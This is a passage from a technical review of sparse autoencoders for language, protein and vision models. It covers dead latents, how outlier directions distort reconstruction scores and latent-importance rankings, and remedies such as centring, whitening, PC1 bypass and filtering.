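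### Centring removes the offset

Starting b at μ, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean from the activations, removes w·μ from every latent's input. Without any auxiliary loss, this reduced the share of dead latents at initialisation from 83% to near zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25% after training with AuxK, while centring kept the share near zero throughout training.

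The extra live latents were useful. Simon and colleagues tested SAEs on 187 known protein properties, counting a property as captured if at least one latent could identify it reliably. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100, while an uncentred SAE with 8,192 captured 73. These results come from one group, and nobody has yet replicated them.

Subtracting the mean from activations can leave more latents dead when a few tokens have massive activations. Those tokens shift the mean, so subtracting it gives all the other tokens an offset. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, a text encoder, 55% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, 89% after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median. Extreme tokens barely move the geometric median, so Simon and colleagues use it by default, though the choice made no practical difference on 15 of their 19 models.

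### A dominant direction survives centring

Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on centred activations, which PC1 still dominated because centring removes an offset but not the variation around it. Their GPT-2 results show that dead latents and tiles are separate problems. In one SAE, 2,962 of 3,072 latents were alive, but few of the most important ones recurred across seeds.

A single coordinate can have both a large offset and a large variance. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes SAEs for a birdsong model whose latents were about 80% dead from the start of training. One of the model's 1,024 coordinates ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. Centring would have removed the offset, but the coordinate would still have varied over a range of about 2,000 and probably dominated the variance. The group instead recorded the activations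 after the next LayerNorm, whose learned scale for that coordinate is close to zero, and training then worked normally.

A dominant direction may also leave latents unused. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only 5,098 of 14,336 latents were alive after centring, and removing PC1 as well raised the number to 7,638. But Delisle and Tan count a latent as alive only if it is active on more than about 0.1% of tokens, so some of the others may activate rarely rather than never.

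### When variance lies in too few directions

Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, is the only case where Simon and colleagues found centring clearly insufficient at a middle layer. Centring reduced the share of dead latents at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. In Evo1, 4 of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Latents that align with those directions have the largest inputs on nearly every token, so TopK seldom selects any others.

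GPT-2 escapes this despite its dominant direction. Most of the variance along that direction comes from a few tokens with massive activations, and TopK ranks latents separately for each token. Making one token's vector longer doesn't change the ranking on that token or any other. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token before measuring how many directions share the variance. They use the effective rank,

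exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along component i. It equals d if all d components have equal variance and 1 if a single component has all of it. Evo1's effective rank was 0.07% of d, while that of a late GPT-2 layer was 46%.

The remedy is PCA whitening, which rotates the activations onto their principal components and scales each to unit variance. It left no dead latents at initialisation in any model. Scaling the original coordinates to unit variance still left 49% dead in Evo1, because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates. The disadvantage of whitening is that the loss then gives as much weight to directions that barely vary as to those that vary most. Researchers have also tried whitening on dominant directions in language models.

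Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of d, but this threshold is only a rough guide. After centring, a layer of ESM3 with an effective rank of 1.4% of d had 21% dead latents, while a layer of the vision model DINOv2-L at 1.3% had only 2%.

A milder version of the problem occurs in language models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that the outputs of attention blocks use fewer directions than the residual stream and that layers with lower effective rank have more dead latents. They trained an SAE with a million latents on Llama-3.1-8B's attention outputs, starting the latents in the directions with the most variance and using SparseAdam, a version of Adam that leaves a latent's momentum unchanged when that latent gets no gradient. The share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1%.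 For Evo1, the same kind of initialisation helped only if it confined every latent to one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

### Dead latents in language models

Outlier dimensions are probably not the main cause of dead latents in language models. The only language models Simon and colleagues tested were GPT-2, two Pythia models and two ModernBERT models, which accounted for 87 of the 454 layers. Some of those layers started with dead latents, including GPT-2's layer 11, where 33% were dead. Centring removed them, and training could produce sparse autoencoders with no dead latents.

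Larger SAEs on language models can still have many dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents stopped activating during training when they took no precautions. They reduced the share to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding AuxK. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 61–83% of latents were dead in three layers of Qwen3-8B without an auxiliary loss and almost none with it. If Simon and colleagues are right about AuxK, its success suggests that few of these latents had permanently negative inputs, but measuring γ in the same layers would be a better test.

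Sparsity pressure can also kill latents during training. Simon and colleagues centred the activations of an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, and trained a ReLU SAE that started with no dead latents. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, about 80% died. They don't analyse why, and centring can't prevent these deaths.

TopK SAEs can have a similar problem when k is small. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on text embeddings from Google's Gemini and found that 29% of latents were dead at k = 64 and 4% at k = 256. AuxK reduced the share at k = 64 to 0.4%.

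AuxK doesn't always help this much. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that dead latents became more common in synthetic data when only about 15 latents were active at a time, even with the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents still activated occasionally, so whether a latent counts as dead depends partly on how much data is used to test it. Simon and colleagues use 100,000 held-out examples, and Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. A latent that activates once in a million tokens would usually count as dead under the first test but not the second.

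## How do outliers distort the scores by which autoencoders are judged?

Researchers judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) mainly by how much of the activations' variance it explains and by how much ablating one of its latents worsens the model's predictions. A dominant direction can distort both scores. An SAE can explain 99.96% of the variance and still miss a third of the variance outside the first principal component, because that component holds nearly all of the total. Latents that tile the dominant direction often rank highest by ablation damage, but they differ from one training run to the next. The size of this second distortion depends partly on how researchers ablate the latents.

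### How a high score can hide a large error

The reconstruction error x − x̂ has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and so does the centred activation. The squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up, so one can compute FVU for each part separately. PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance and everything else, the content, holds 1 − w₁, which gives

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

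In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, less than 0.3% of the total error lay along PC1. The first term is therefore negligible, and

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

They call this the dominance factor. It is 10 when the first principal component (PC1) holds 90% of the variance and 100 when PC1 holds 99%. In nine models, the measured ratio differed from the dominance factor by less than 0.2%.

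Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. On test text, PC1 held 99.888% of the variance, so the factor is about 890. The SAEs left only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but that is 33% of the variance outside PC1. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and nothing else would already explain 99.89% of the total variance, and the real SAEs scored less than 0.08 percentage points higher.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio of content to total FVU |
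|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.92% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Among the nine models, Qwen's SAEs explain the largest share of the variance and Gemma-2-9B's explain the smallest. When PC1 is excluded, Qwen's explain the smallest share of the remaining variance and Pythia-70M's explain the largest. Comparisons within one model are safer because w₁ is fixed for a given layer and text, so total FVU still ranks SAEs correctly as long as all of them reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly.

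Another common test replaces x with its reconstruction x̂ inside the model and measures how much the prediction loss rises. This test doesn't depend on variance, but researchers usually report the result as the fraction of loss recovered relative to setting the whole residual stream to zero, which has a similar flaw. Gao and colleagues warn that zeroing does so much damage that even poor SAEs score well. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but with its reconstructions GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation. A dominant direction probably contributes to the problem. In Qwen, fixing the PC1 component at its average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats, so reconstructing that one direction may account for much of the recovered loss.

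### How common the problem is in released SAEs

Delisle and Tan also measured the ratio of content to total FVU in about fifty SAEs that other groups had released. A ratio near 1 means the usual score is a fair guide to the error outside PC1. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for seven Qwen models, and Gemma Scope 2 is Google's collection for its Gemma 3 models.

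| Collection | Model tested | Median ratio | What limits the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02 | No start, end or padding tokens |
| OpenAI's SAEs | GPT-2 | 1.03 | Every token scaled to unit length |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 1.05 | No start, end or padding tokens |
| Pythia SAE | Pythia-160M | 1.49 | Long texts, so few first tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 2.1 | No start, end or padding tokens |
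| Qwen Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | Nothing |
| Qwen Scope, extreme tokens removed | Qwen3-8B | About 1.03 | Filter on vector length |

Some ratios differed from the medians. At the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, the ratio was 1.56 for all four SAEs tested, although their total FVU ranged from 15% to 25%. The formula predicts the identical ratios, since the factor depends on the activations and not on the SAE.

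Normalisation explains the low ratio for GPT-2. OpenAI's SAEs receive each token's vector scaled to unit length, and Delisle and Tan scored them that way. A first token then counts no more than any other, so one such token in 128 contributes less than 1% of the summed squared lengths. When they converted the same SAE's reconstructions back to the original scale, the ratio was 10.9. A good argument for scoring the normalised vectors is that the model's blocks also receive normalised vectors. *Size Doesn't Matter* reports that swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

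Normalisation has this effect only if it scales each token separately. *Gemma Scope* (2024) mentions scaling the inputs to an average squared length of 1, but multiplying all activations by one number leaves w₁ unchanged. The low ratio in that collection comes from leaving out special tokens, which in Gemma-2-2B lowers PC1's share from 77% to 15%. Gemma Scope 2 leaves out the same tokens and still has a ratio of 2.1. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found that massive activations disappear from Gemma 2 without the start token but persist at a smaller size in Gemma 3, which probably explains the difference.

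Leaving out the start token helps only if the text has one. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, the first principal component still accounted for 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position.

The released Pythia-160M SAE shows how much the score can depend on the length of the texts.

| Tokens per text | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
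|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% | 8.1 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% | 3.0 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% | 1.5 |

First tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts, so PC1 holds less of the variance. Total FVU rises fivefold from the top row to the bottom, although the SAE is the same and its error outside PC1 falls slightly. Vision models can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, SAEs had a total FVU of 1.3% and a content FVU of 34%. In a version with registers, which are extra tokens that take over the role of the outliers, total FVU was 43% and content FVU was 44%.

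### When outliers make the score too low

Qwen Scope's ratio is high for a different reason. Its training data left out activations of extreme length. Delisle and Tan did not know the cutoff, so they tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. At layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. At layer 30, the cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing and the ratio stayed near 4, so a single cutoff may not suit every layer.

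On unfiltered text, the tokens that these SAEs can't reconstruct may raise or lower the total score. At layer 7, one SAE had a total FVU of 102%, slightly worse than always predicting the mean activation. At layer 18, an SAE explained 67% of the variance on filtered text and 77% on unfiltered text, because the additional tokens added even more variance than error. Yet with those tokens included, the error outside PC1 was about 21 times the variance outside PC1.

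Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, independently found a similar problem. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error in the SAEs they used. They excluded tokens whose squared length exceeded 20 times the median. In their other four models, this exclusion changed the variance explained by less than 0.03. They did not centre the activations before computing the score, so their figures are not directly comparable with Delisle and Tan's.

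An average can also hide failures on long vectors. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, a standard SAE for Qwen3-8B explained 77% of the variance overall, but on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, its reconstructions were 9.5 times too long and its score was −184, where 1 is perfect. The two figures must average over tokens in different ways, since a failure of that size would pull a pooled score far below 77%. Equal reconstruction scores also don't imply equally useful latents. A modified SAE that relied less on vector length explained the same 77% overall, but its best single latent identified a labelled concept with 81% accuracy on average, compared with 67% for the standard SAE.

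Filtering makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't necessarily improve the SAE. When Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on filtered activations, the FVU on ordinary tokens in GPT-2 was 13.4%, compared with 13.6% for SAEs trained on all activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B it was 34.3%, compared with 27.8%.

### The most important latents are the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero on every token, passing the altered reconstruction to the model and recording how much the average prediction loss rose. In five models with a strong PC1, the most important latents recurred across seeds much less often than the dictionary as a whole, although one would expect them to recur reliably because they should depend mostly on the model. Delisle and Tan's summary gives sharing rates of 5–11% for the top 50 latents, compared with 47–63% for the whole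 dictionary. Their ranking of every live latent gives a slightly wider range for the top 50, from 4% to 13%.

| Sharing (%) | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0 | 6.0 | 39.0 | 62.0 | 47.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 22.5 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 63.8 | 49.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.0 | 6.0 | 52.8 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
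| Pythia-6.9B | 20.0 | 4.0 | 55.5 | 71.6 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 39.5 | 63.2 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100.0 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.5 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 58.1 |

The inversion is weak in Llama and absent in the two Gemma models. Llama's top-50 rate was 56% in the comparison of sparsity methods, which ranked only 1,500 latents. Delisle and Tan attribute the weaker effect in Llama to its tiles being active almost only on the start token, which reduces the share of total ablation damage that comes from latents aligned with PC1.

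The inversion affects only the very top of the ranking. Among the top 300 latents, sharing is above the dictionary-wide rate in every model in the table. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive rank correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19. But researchers usually choose latents to study from the top of the ranking, for instance when tracing how a model produces a particular behaviour.

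Across the ten models, top-50 sharing falls as PC1's share of the variance rises, with a correlation of −0.93. The models also differ in size, training data and design, so this is limited evidence for a cause. A comparison within Pythia-1.4B is more convincing. At blocks 3 and 12, PC1 held 93–94% of the variance, and top-50 sharing was 14% and 8%. At the final block, PC1 held only 11%, and top-50 sharing was 96%, well above the dictionary's 65%. This experiment used two seeds.

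### Why removing one tile does so much damage

Tiles make up about 1% of live latents, but their share of the total ablation damage is 2 to 66 times as large, probably because the tiles no longer cancel each other outside PC1 when one is removed.

Delisle and Tan took the top 50 latents one at a time and removed only the part of each that lay outside PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. It did 78% as much in Pythia-6.9B and 71% as much in Llama.

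The result shows that losing part of PC1 is not the main source of the damage, but it doesn't prove that cancellation is. The figure was even higher in the Gemma models, at about 106%, although most of their top latents are not tiles. An ordinary latent has almost no component along PC1, so removing the part outside PC1 removes nearly all of the latent. Removing latents together gives better evidence, because it disrupts less of the cancellation. In GPT-2, removing the top 50 latents one at a time raised the loss by a total of 4.8 nats. Removing all 455 aligned latents at once, a group that should include nearly all of those 50, raised it by only 2.4 nats.

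In GPT-2, most of the inversion also depends on a single prediction per text. When Delisle and Tan excluded the prediction made at the first token from the ranking, top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 70% with the same SAEs. Tiles therefore rank so high in GPT-2 mainly because removing them spoils the model's prediction of the second token.

### Zeroing a latent or replacing its value

Setting a latent to zero may itself exaggerate the importance of tiles, because it produces a reconstruction that the SAE would never produce on that token. Resample ablation instead replaces a latent's value with values drawn from other text. Delisle and Tan tried three versions, with 16 draws for each latent:

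- Any value: they replaced the latent's value on every token, and the draws included zeros.
- Positive values: they left zeros alone and replaced each positive value with another positive value of the same latent.
- Positive values by position: they also drew the new value from a similar position in the text.

The table shows sharing among the top 50 latents under each method. It also includes a gradient-based estimate, which multiplies a latent's value by how sensitive the loss is to that value.

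| Sharing (%) | Zeroing | Gradient | Any value | Positive values | Positive values by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 50.5 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
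| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 45.5 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 |

Replacing activations with values drawn from the full range, zeros included, gives much the same result as zeroing them, probably because most latents are inactive on most tokens and so most draws are zero. Drawing only positive values changes the result substantially. In GPT-2, sharing rises to 83%, far above the rate for the whole dictionary, and the inversion disappears. In Pythia-1.4B, sharing rises only to 27.5%, and the inversion remains. When the draws also match the position, Pythia-1.4B is the only model still far below its dictionary-wide rate, while Qwen is roughly level with its own. The ablation method therefore causes part of the inversion, and in some models most of it.

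The differences between models may reflect how constant their outliers are. In GPT-2 and Llama, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from the first token, where massive activations have nearly the same size in every text. A value drawn from another text is therefore close to the original and barely disturbs the cancellation. In Qwen and the Pythia models, PC1 remains dominant without the first token, so a tile's value probably varies more and a random draw disturbs the cancellation more. Delisle and Tan did not test this explanation.

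Zeroing a latent shows whether the model's predictions depend on the latent being active, while resampling its positive values shows whether they depend on its exact value. Resampling isn't always better, since it would give no importance to a latent that always takes the same value when active, even if removing that latent ruined the predictions. The gradient estimate doesn't replace any values, and it still gives low sharing in all five affected models, even putting Gemma-2-2B below its dictionary-wide rate of 58%. However, multiplying a gradient by a latent's value approximates the effect of zeroing it, so the gradient estimate isn't fully independent of zeroing.

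### How far other work supports the inversion

No one appears to have replicated the inversion or published a reply to it yet, but Delisle and Tan did repeat the GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds and obtained the same top-50 rate of 5.5%. Requiring each latent to match a different latent in the other SAE changed the rate by less than 0.3 percentage points.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared SAEs across seeds, models, layers and dictionary sizes. It found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little individual effect. This can be true alongside the earlier results, despite the apparent contradiction. About half of a typical dictionary does not recur, and tiles are only about 1% of it, so unstable latents can be unimportant on average even if a few dozen of them top the ranking.

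The measure of sharing is also open to question because it compares only decoder directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output. A good reconstruction score also does not show that an SAE has found the right latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data.

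## How can features be read reliably when outliers are present?

The most reliable approach is to handle the dominant direction, PC1, separately. Researchers can remove PC1 from the activations before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is called PC1 bypass, or they can keep an existing SAE and exclude the latents that align with PC1 from the importance ranking. Where PC1 is strong, both methods make the top-ranked latents recur across seeds, and in some models researchers can then use those latents to change the model's behaviour. Neither method makes the whole dictionary much more reproducible.

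| Treatment | What it changes | New SAE needed? | What happens to PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding first tokens | Which tokens count | Only if training excludes them too | Shrinks if the outliers occur only there |
| PC1 bypass | The SAE's input and output | Yes | Goes around the SAE |
| Post-hoc filter | Which latents enter the ranking | No | Stays in the dictionary |
| PCA whitening | The scale of every direction | Yes | Stays, with much less weight |

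Mean-centring is not in the table because it removes a constant offset and leaves PC1 in place.

### Leaving out the first token

Excluding the first position of each text lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, as Delisle and Tan found, but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. PC1 still dominates in Qwen, but less than the percentage suggests, because the ratio of its variance to that of all other directions together fell by more than half, from about 770 to about 310.

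The models differ in where their outliers occur. First tokens make up about 1.3% of the tokens in these short texts, while tokens with very large activations make up 1.4% in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. Nearly all of these large-activation tokens could be first tokens in GPT-2, but roughly a third in Qwen and more than half in Pythia must come later. Consistent with this, excluding the first position lowers PC1's share to 4% in GPT-2 but only to 92% in Pythia-1.4B.

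A start token explains part of this. Llama's tokeniser puts one before every text, and the massive activations occur on it. Without the start token, PC1 stays dominant in Llama even after the exclusion. Neither Qwen's tokeniser nor GPT-2's adds a start token, but GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, which could mark the first position just as well.

Delisle and Tan also replaced each token's PC1 component with the average for its position. This barely changed the prediction loss in GPT-2 (3.929 to 3.933 nats) or Llama (2.600 both times), but in Qwen the loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44. The position average therefore preserves nearly everything GPT-2 and Llama use from PC1, whereas Qwen also uses the variation in PC1 between tokens at the same position.

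It is easy to exclude the wrong tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first slot of each text lowered PC1's share from 77% to 67%, while also dropping all special tokens lowered it to 15%. With a limit of 512 tokens, dropping the first slot changed nothing, which suggests that padding occupied that slot and the start token came later. Finding the start token by its token ID is therefore safer than finding it by its position.

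Leaving first tokens out of SAE training also means that the SAE never learns to reconstruct them. In a ten-seed experiment on GPT-2, leaving them out raised sharing among the 50 most important latents from 5.5% to 40%, while bypass raised it to 65%. Filtering out long vectors causes a similar problem. With reconstructions from an SAE trained that way, GPT-2's loss on unfiltered text was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE.

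### Sending PC1 around the autoencoder

PC1 bypass keeps every token and removes one direction. It has four steps:

1. Average the training activations to get μ, and find the unit vector v along the first principal component of the centred activations.
2. For each activation x, compute its PC1 coefficient, c = v·(x − μ), and subtract the component cv.
3. Train the SAE on the remainder, r = (x − μ) − cv.
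4. Before passing the reconstruction to the language model, add μ and cv back.

The full reconstruction is

x̂ = μ + SAE(r) + cv

Since c comes directly from the input, the PC1 component returns exactly, and the language model keeps the signal it uses for attention sinks.

The invented five-token table at the start shows the effect. After centring, token 1 was (1, 0, 2,400, −1,600) and token 2 was (−2, 1, −599, 402). PC1 is close to (0, 0, 0.83, −0.55), so the two tokens' coefficients on it are about 2,884 and −721. Subtracting the PC1 components leaves about (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−2, 1, 1.2, 1.8), which removes both the spike and the offsets of −599 and 402 that centring had given to token 2.

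The table below gives cross-seed sharing, in percent, among the 50 most important latents for standard SAEs, the same SAEs with the post-hoc filter, and bypass. It then gives sharing across the whole dictionary and the relative reduction in content FVU.

| Model | Top 50, standard | Top 50, filter | Top 50, bypass | Dictionary, standard → bypass | Content FVU reduction with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
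| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 46.6 → 44.3 | 2.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 49.0 → 46.5 | 1.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 62.9 → 58.7 | 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 62.4 → 61.1 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 66.2 → 68.0 | 4.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 47.8 → 61.4 | 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 58.1 → 62.1 | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 58.1 → 60.6 | 0.8% |

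In the six models where the most important latents had been the least reproducible, bypass raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content FVU fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. The rise in prediction loss from using the reconstructions inside the language model also shrank, by 44% in Qwen and 8% in GPT-2.

A bypass SAE has a small advantage over a standard one because it uses the PC1 coefficient in addition to its 64 active latents. Delisle and Tan therefore also trained bypass SAEs with 63 active latents plus the coefficient. These kept 99.4% of the improvement in content FVU in Qwen and between 68% and 80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. Prediction loss still improved in every model except GPT-2, where it was 4.116 nats with the smaller bypass SAE and 4.114 with the standard one.

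Removing one direction seems to be enough. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised top-50 sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 components gave 74–90%. The choice of direction also matters. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations at once, on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. Top-50 sharing was 83–93% after they removed PC1 from each set, but at most 3.3% after they removed a random direction.

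Bypass isn't useful where PC1 is weak. At the last block of Pythia-1.4B, it lowered top-50 sharing only from 96% to 92%. No other group has replicated any of these results.

### Filtering the ranking

The post-hoc filter works on a finished SAE without retraining or otherwise changing it. It drops from the importance ranking every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes only 0.7–3.9% of the live latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur across seeds, about as many as with bypass.

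The new top 50 have smaller individual effects. In GPT-2, removing one of them raises the loss by an average of 0.013 nats, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50, where the effect came mainly from tiles. With bypass the average is 0.014, so the filter probably isn't hiding a large group of important latents that bypass would reveal.

The filter improves only the ranking. The tiles still take up places on tokens with massive activations, and the reconstruction error stays the same.

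In narrow models, the 0.01 threshold can also remove latents that align with the outlier only by chance. A random direction in d dimensions has an average alignment of 1/d. In Pythia-70M, where d is 512, roughly 2.4% of random directions would exceed the threshold, and the filter removed 3.9% of the live latents. More than half of the removed latents might therefore have had nothing to do with the outlier. At d = 4,096, random directions practically never exceed the threshold.

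SAEs trained with an added L1 penalty need different treatment. At the strongest penalty in the GPT-2 sweep, the filter would discard more than two fifths of the dictionary, even though most of the discarded latents recur. The filter suits SAEs in which partial alignment is a sign of tiling, so far mainly those trained with TopK and similar methods.

### Whitening language-model activations

PCA whitening, which prevented dead latents in Evo1, also stops PC1 from dominating because it gives every principal component the same variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) applied it to Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and scored the SAEs on SAEBench, a set of SAE tests.

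| Test | ReLU, standard → whitened | TopK, standard → whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 → 0.772 | 0.837 → 0.794 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent | 0.757 → 0.812 | 0.754 → 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 → 0.271 | 0.311 → 0.304 |
| Affecting only the targeted class | 0.021 → 0.098 | 0.141 → 0.152 |

In the last two tests, researchers zero 20 latents and measure the effect on a classifier. In one, they check whether it stops relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it identifies professions. In the other, they check whether it loses accuracy only on the class they targeted. Whitening improved both scores for ReLU SAEs but made no significant difference for TopK. Even after whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored below the standard TopK ones on both tests, so whitening may correct a weakness that TopK doesn't have. Accuracy with the best single latent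 rose by about 5 percentage points for both types. The variance explained fell by about 5% in relative terms.

These results don't show whether whitening removes tiles, because Sarawatula and Klindt didn't measure PC1 alignment or agreement between seeds. They also averaged results across the two models, although PC1 is much stronger in Pythia-160M than in Gemma-2-2B.

Delisle and Tan compared whitening with bypass directly, using 64 coefficients per token for each method.

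| Qwen-2.5-7B | Standard | Bypass | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content FVU | 32.3% | 20.2% | 19.6% |
| Total FVU | 0.040% | 0.025% | 0.096% |
| Prediction loss, nats | 2.505 | 2.465 | 2.465 |

Whitening reduced the content error slightly more than bypass did, but it multiplied the total error by 2.4. About three quarters of that total, calculated from these figures, lay along PC1. Whitening shrinks PC1 during training, so small errors there add little to the SAE's training loss, but restoring the original scale makes them large. This did not visibly harm the predictions in Qwen, but in GPT-2 whitening raised the loss from 4.114 to 4.136 nats.

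Their version of whitening is also milder than full whitening. To avoid magnifying directions that barely vary, they divided each component by √(λᵢ + ε) instead of √λᵢ, where λᵢ is the component's variance and ε is one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. The variance of Qwen's other directions averages only about ε/300, so the formula scales nearly all of them by the same factor. Its main effect is to shrink PC1 a hundredfold relative to the rest, which may be why the results are so close to those of bypass. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how full whitening would perform.

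### Do the latents become easier to read?

A latent that recurs across seeds isn't necessarily easy to interpret. Delisle and Tan tested this in three ways, with mixed results.

For the first test, a language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent from texts that activated it. A second model used the description to predict which new texts would activate the latent. The score is the chance that the second model rated an activating text above a non-activating one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages for the 100 most important latents, with Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small swapping roles.

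| Model | Qwen describes, standard → bypass | Mistral describes, standard → bypass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.665 → 0.715 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.566 → 0.737 | 0.626 → 0.708 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 → 0.732 | 0.669 → 0.743 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568 → 0.757 | 0.645 → 0.737 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.586 → 0.699 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.831 → 0.733 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 → 0.760 | 0.789 → 0.751 |
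| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 → 0.768 | 0.728 → 0.757 |

Scores rose in five models, fell in two and barely changed in Gemma-2-9B. In the five that improved, some standard scores had been close to chance, and bypass brought them near those of randomly chosen latents. The gain was less robust on harder examples, in which a similar latent was active. When Mistral wrote the descriptions, scores on those examples fell slightly in GPT-2 and Qwen.

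The decline in Llama may not be a real loss. Its tiles are active almost only on the start token, which is easy to describe and recognise, so a group of seed-dependent latents could score well. A good description score therefore can't establish that a latent is a feature of the model.

In a second test, Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on 20 latents to recognise the sentiment of reviews, the topic of news or the emotion in a message. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, although single results moved by up to three. The small average change is unsurprising, because the latents were chosen by how well they predicted the labels, not by how much damage ablating them caused. PC1 also contributes little to these tasks. Classifiers that used the whole activation vector did equally well with or without it, at about 80% in GPT-2.

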